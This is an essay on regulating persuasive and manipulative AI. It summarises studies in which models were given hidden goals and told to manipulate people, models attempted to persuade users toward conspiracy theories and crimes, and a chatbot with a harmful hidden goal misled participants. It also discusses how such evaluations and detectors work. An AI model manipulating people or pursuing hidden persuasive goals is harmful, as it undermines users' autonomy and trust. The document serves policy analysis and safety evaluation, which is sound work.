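Suppose a law covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the estimates that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used, it would cover GPT-4o (about 3.8 × 10²⁵) but not Llama 3.1 8B (about 7.5 × 10²³, a fiftieth as much). Legislators could lower the limit to cover the small model, but the law would then also apply to many other small models that people use to translate emails or summarise documents.

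Size is also a poor guide to which large model persuades best. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which the researchers believed to be considerably larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans and found that Anthropic's Claude models persuaded people most and Grok least. Telling GPT-4.1 to use information reduced its effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, although such instructions had made most models more persuasive in the earlier research. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that an instruction that is risky for one model is risky for another.

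Chen and colleagues think recent gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive. In their first experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But their experiments compared models from different companies, which differ in training as well as ability.

Burtell and Woodside expected the spread of persuasive AI to undermine any regulation of it. In 2023 they calculated that anyone could run an open model the size of GPT-3 on rented computers for less than $20 an hour. Many open models now run on a laptop. Banning the publication of open models wouldn't fully solve the problem, because models can also be stolen and, as Burtell and Woodside point out, a stolen model's parameters can be copied across the internet, unlike a stolen centrifuge.

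A rule for the largest models could still be worthwhile, because it would cover the chatbots most people already use. Someone with a persuasive model on a laptop has to find voters who will talk to it, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI without being paid. But the rule would do little about a hostile group that already has an audience.

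### How researchers test for manipulation

A regulator who wanted to ban manipulative models, whatever their size, would need a test for them. Google DeepMind's is among the most thorough. Akbulut and colleagues ran it on Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies covering public policy, investment and health. It works like this:

1. A participant gives an opinion, such as how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one.
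2. She discusses it with the model for at least five rounds, or reads information cards that favour one side.
3. The model has a hidden goal. In one version, researchers also tell it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they tell it not to deceive anyone.
4. She gives her opinion again and decides whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing part of her bonus.
5. In the policy studies, another AI model checks each reply for eight manipulative cues, including false promises and appeals to guilt.

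The test measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, to 30.3%, but didn't reliably change more minds. People were less likely to move towards the model's position after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so after it disparaged other groups. An inspector who only counted cues could therefore rank an ineffective model as more dangerous than an effective one.

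Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health. Without instructions to manipulate, it strengthened existing beliefs about health less often than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons. A model might pass a test on British policy but fail one on Indian investments, so a regulator would need many expensive studies for each model, and developers release new models every few months.

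Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and food supplements because they could not justify causing participants real harm. The European Union's ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a test like this can supply only indirect evidence of that harm.

Researchers can avoid using human participants by testing what a model will try to persuade people of. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The model is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays a user who mostly rejects the statement, and a third judges whether each message tries to persuade, regardless of success. The 600 statements range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to serious crimes.

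Many leading models tried to persuade even on harmful subjects. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, report that Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught subjects. After they told Google about their results, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme subjects less often, by more than 50 percentage points. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that later Gemini models attempted it more often again, so a regulator couldn't rely on test results from an earlier model. People can also remove a model's safeguards.

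FAR.AI's test is good at finding models that will promote terrorism, but it can't identify unlawful political persuasion, because persuading someone of a political view is normally legal. The models in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues argued for the assigned position in every conversation. A law that treated every attempt to persuade as a violation would also forbid a model from convincing someone that light travels faster than sound.

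### Tests that disagree

A rule that restricts models by how persuasive they are needs a persuasion test that regulators can defend in court. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven of the models came first on at least one test. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Among the five most advanced models, which lawmakers would probably be most concerned with, the average was zero.

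Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Refusals explain part of this difference. In one of the three manipulation tests, a model has to trick another into saying a secret word, and Claude refused to play.

Another test asked models to defend false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did defend a falsehood, it convinced a simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the typical model. A model that is able to manipulate people can therefore still score low because it declines to.

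The tests were mostly simulated conversations with other AI models, and tests with humans might produce different rankings. Still, a developer whose product failed one test could point to another that it passed. Regulators would do better to report a model's willingness to persuade separately from its ability. Willingness may be what matters for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, but any user can alter an open-weight model, so regulators would need to know what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

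### Searching a billion messages

Regulators could instead scan what the models write, but if manipulative messages are rare, as they may be, most of the messages a detector flags could be innocent. To illustrate with invented figures, if people received a billion AI messages, of which 0.1% were manipulative, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both manipulative and innocent messages would flag about 51 million. About 50 million of those would be innocent.

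| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Innocent | 49,950,000 | 949,050,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 50,900,000 | 949,100,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector catches 950,000 manipulative messages but wrongly flags about 50 million innocent ones. The share of flags that are correct is:

950,000 ÷ 50,900,000 ≈ 1.9%

If the regulator blocked every flagged message, more than 98% of the blocked messages would not be manipulative. Having people check the flags instead, at 30 seconds each, would take about 424,000 hours. For even half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to be right 99.9% of the time. That accuracy would be hard to reach when philosophers disagree about whether a guilt trip is manipulation. People or software would also have to read a billion private messages.

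Relying on complaints would avoid the scanning, but victims may not notice anything wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that how strongly people felt the persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The same imperfect detector is much more useful for comparing systems. Suppose an inspector runs it on 1,000 replies from each of two chatbots. A chatbot that never manipulates anyone would get about 50 flags, all of them wrong. One that manipulates in 30% of its replies, roughly the rate that Akbulut and colleagues found under explicit instructions, would get about 320. The inspector couldn't trust any single flag, but the difference would be a good reason to investigate the second chatbot. The comparison is less reliable if one chatbot discusses subjects that cause more detector errors, such as grief. It fails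 for a chatbot that manipulates people in one reply out of 1,000, because that would add only about one flag.

A detector can also warn the person in the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, highlighted the wording and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without the warnings.

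This is encouraging, since simply labelling content as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. But every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when most warnings are false. People might learn to ignore warnings or start distrusting good advice. Users can at least dismiss a mistaken warning and still read the message, which a ban would remove.

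### What inspectors could examine instead

The experiments suggest several things that inspectors could look for inside a company:

- Instructions: has anyone told the model to promote a view or hide its purpose?
- Training targets: does the model earn a reward when users change their opinions or stay longer?
- Reply selection: does software generate several replies and send whichever it predicts will change the user's mind most?
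- Training data: did the company collect conversations together with how far each one moved the user's opinion?
- Speed and length: how much can the chatbot write, and how fast?

The small Llama model would have been easy to identify in this way because the researchers had a large set of conversations labelled with the change in opinion, and a model that predicted which reply would change it most. A company would struggle to explain why an ordinary customer service chatbot needed either. A law could forbid companies to train or select political replies for their effect on users' opinions. It would not have to define manipulation, and it would not affect a tutor trained with rewards for correct answers. Universities and health services might need exemptions.

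Inspectors could check a chatbot's speed and message length without visiting the company that runs it. In the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to roughly 55 words every 92 seconds, it made about 12 claims and lost its advantage over coached debaters. An election authority could set such a limit for official campaign chatbots only, so that others, such as chemistry tutors, could still respond quickly.

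The authority might also need to inspect for only part of the year, because the AI's effect on opinion fades. Five to ten months after the conversations, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so persuasion matters most in the weeks before a vote. Repeated conversations might have longer-lasting effects, though.

Inspection would still miss a lot. OpenAI's newer post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI intended this, so an inspector might have seen nothing wrong with its training targets. After an inspector leaves, a campaign can change a chatbot's instructions in seconds. Inspectors can demand records from a company with an office and staff, but they wouldn't know whom to visit if an anonymous group were using a downloaded model.

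### Persuaders in other countries

Burtell and Woodside point out that the internet is global and that few countries have the infrastructure to restrict international traffic, with China a partial exception. A national ban might therefore do little to stop foreign persuasive agents, especially in disinformation campaigns. For example, a group abroad could run an open model on rented computers to chat with voters through thousands of fake accounts. Even the European Union's largest fines wouldn't deter a group with no money or staff in Europe.

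The target country could still order messaging services and social networks to close the accounts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI becomes more powerful, which would make new accounts harder to create. These measures would reduce the campaign's reach without stopping the model, and the identity checks would also make life harder for people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

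Burtell and Woodside think international regulation may be necessary because national rules are weak against foreign agents. They think any system that reserves persuasive AI for trusted users would face a major obstacle, because many countries would be unlikely to trust each other with it. A government that licensed its own health ministry to use persuasive AI would probably object if a rival state licensed its intelligence service.

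Burtell and Woodside suggest that a universal moratorium "with significant enforcement teeth" could get around the need for governments to agree on who deserves to use persuasive AI, because nobody would be allowed to. But they add that a moratorium would still run into the other problems they had raised, including the breadth of a ban.

Under a moratorium, governments wouldn't have to trust each other to use AI persuasion well, but they would still have to trust each other not to use it secretly. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant, but a persuasive model fits on a laptop and can run alongside legal software. Each government might suspect the others of cheating and so keep a system of its own. Strong enforcement would require states to open their computers, and perhaps their intelligence services, to foreign inspectors.

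Existing commitments are much weaker. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code doesn't ask them to stop persuading people, and it would probably not cover a small model like Llama 3.1 8B. Akbulut and colleagues (2026) describe it as voluntary, and it is a commitment by companies rather than an agreement between states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats manipulation as a risk, but it doesn't oblige any government to act.
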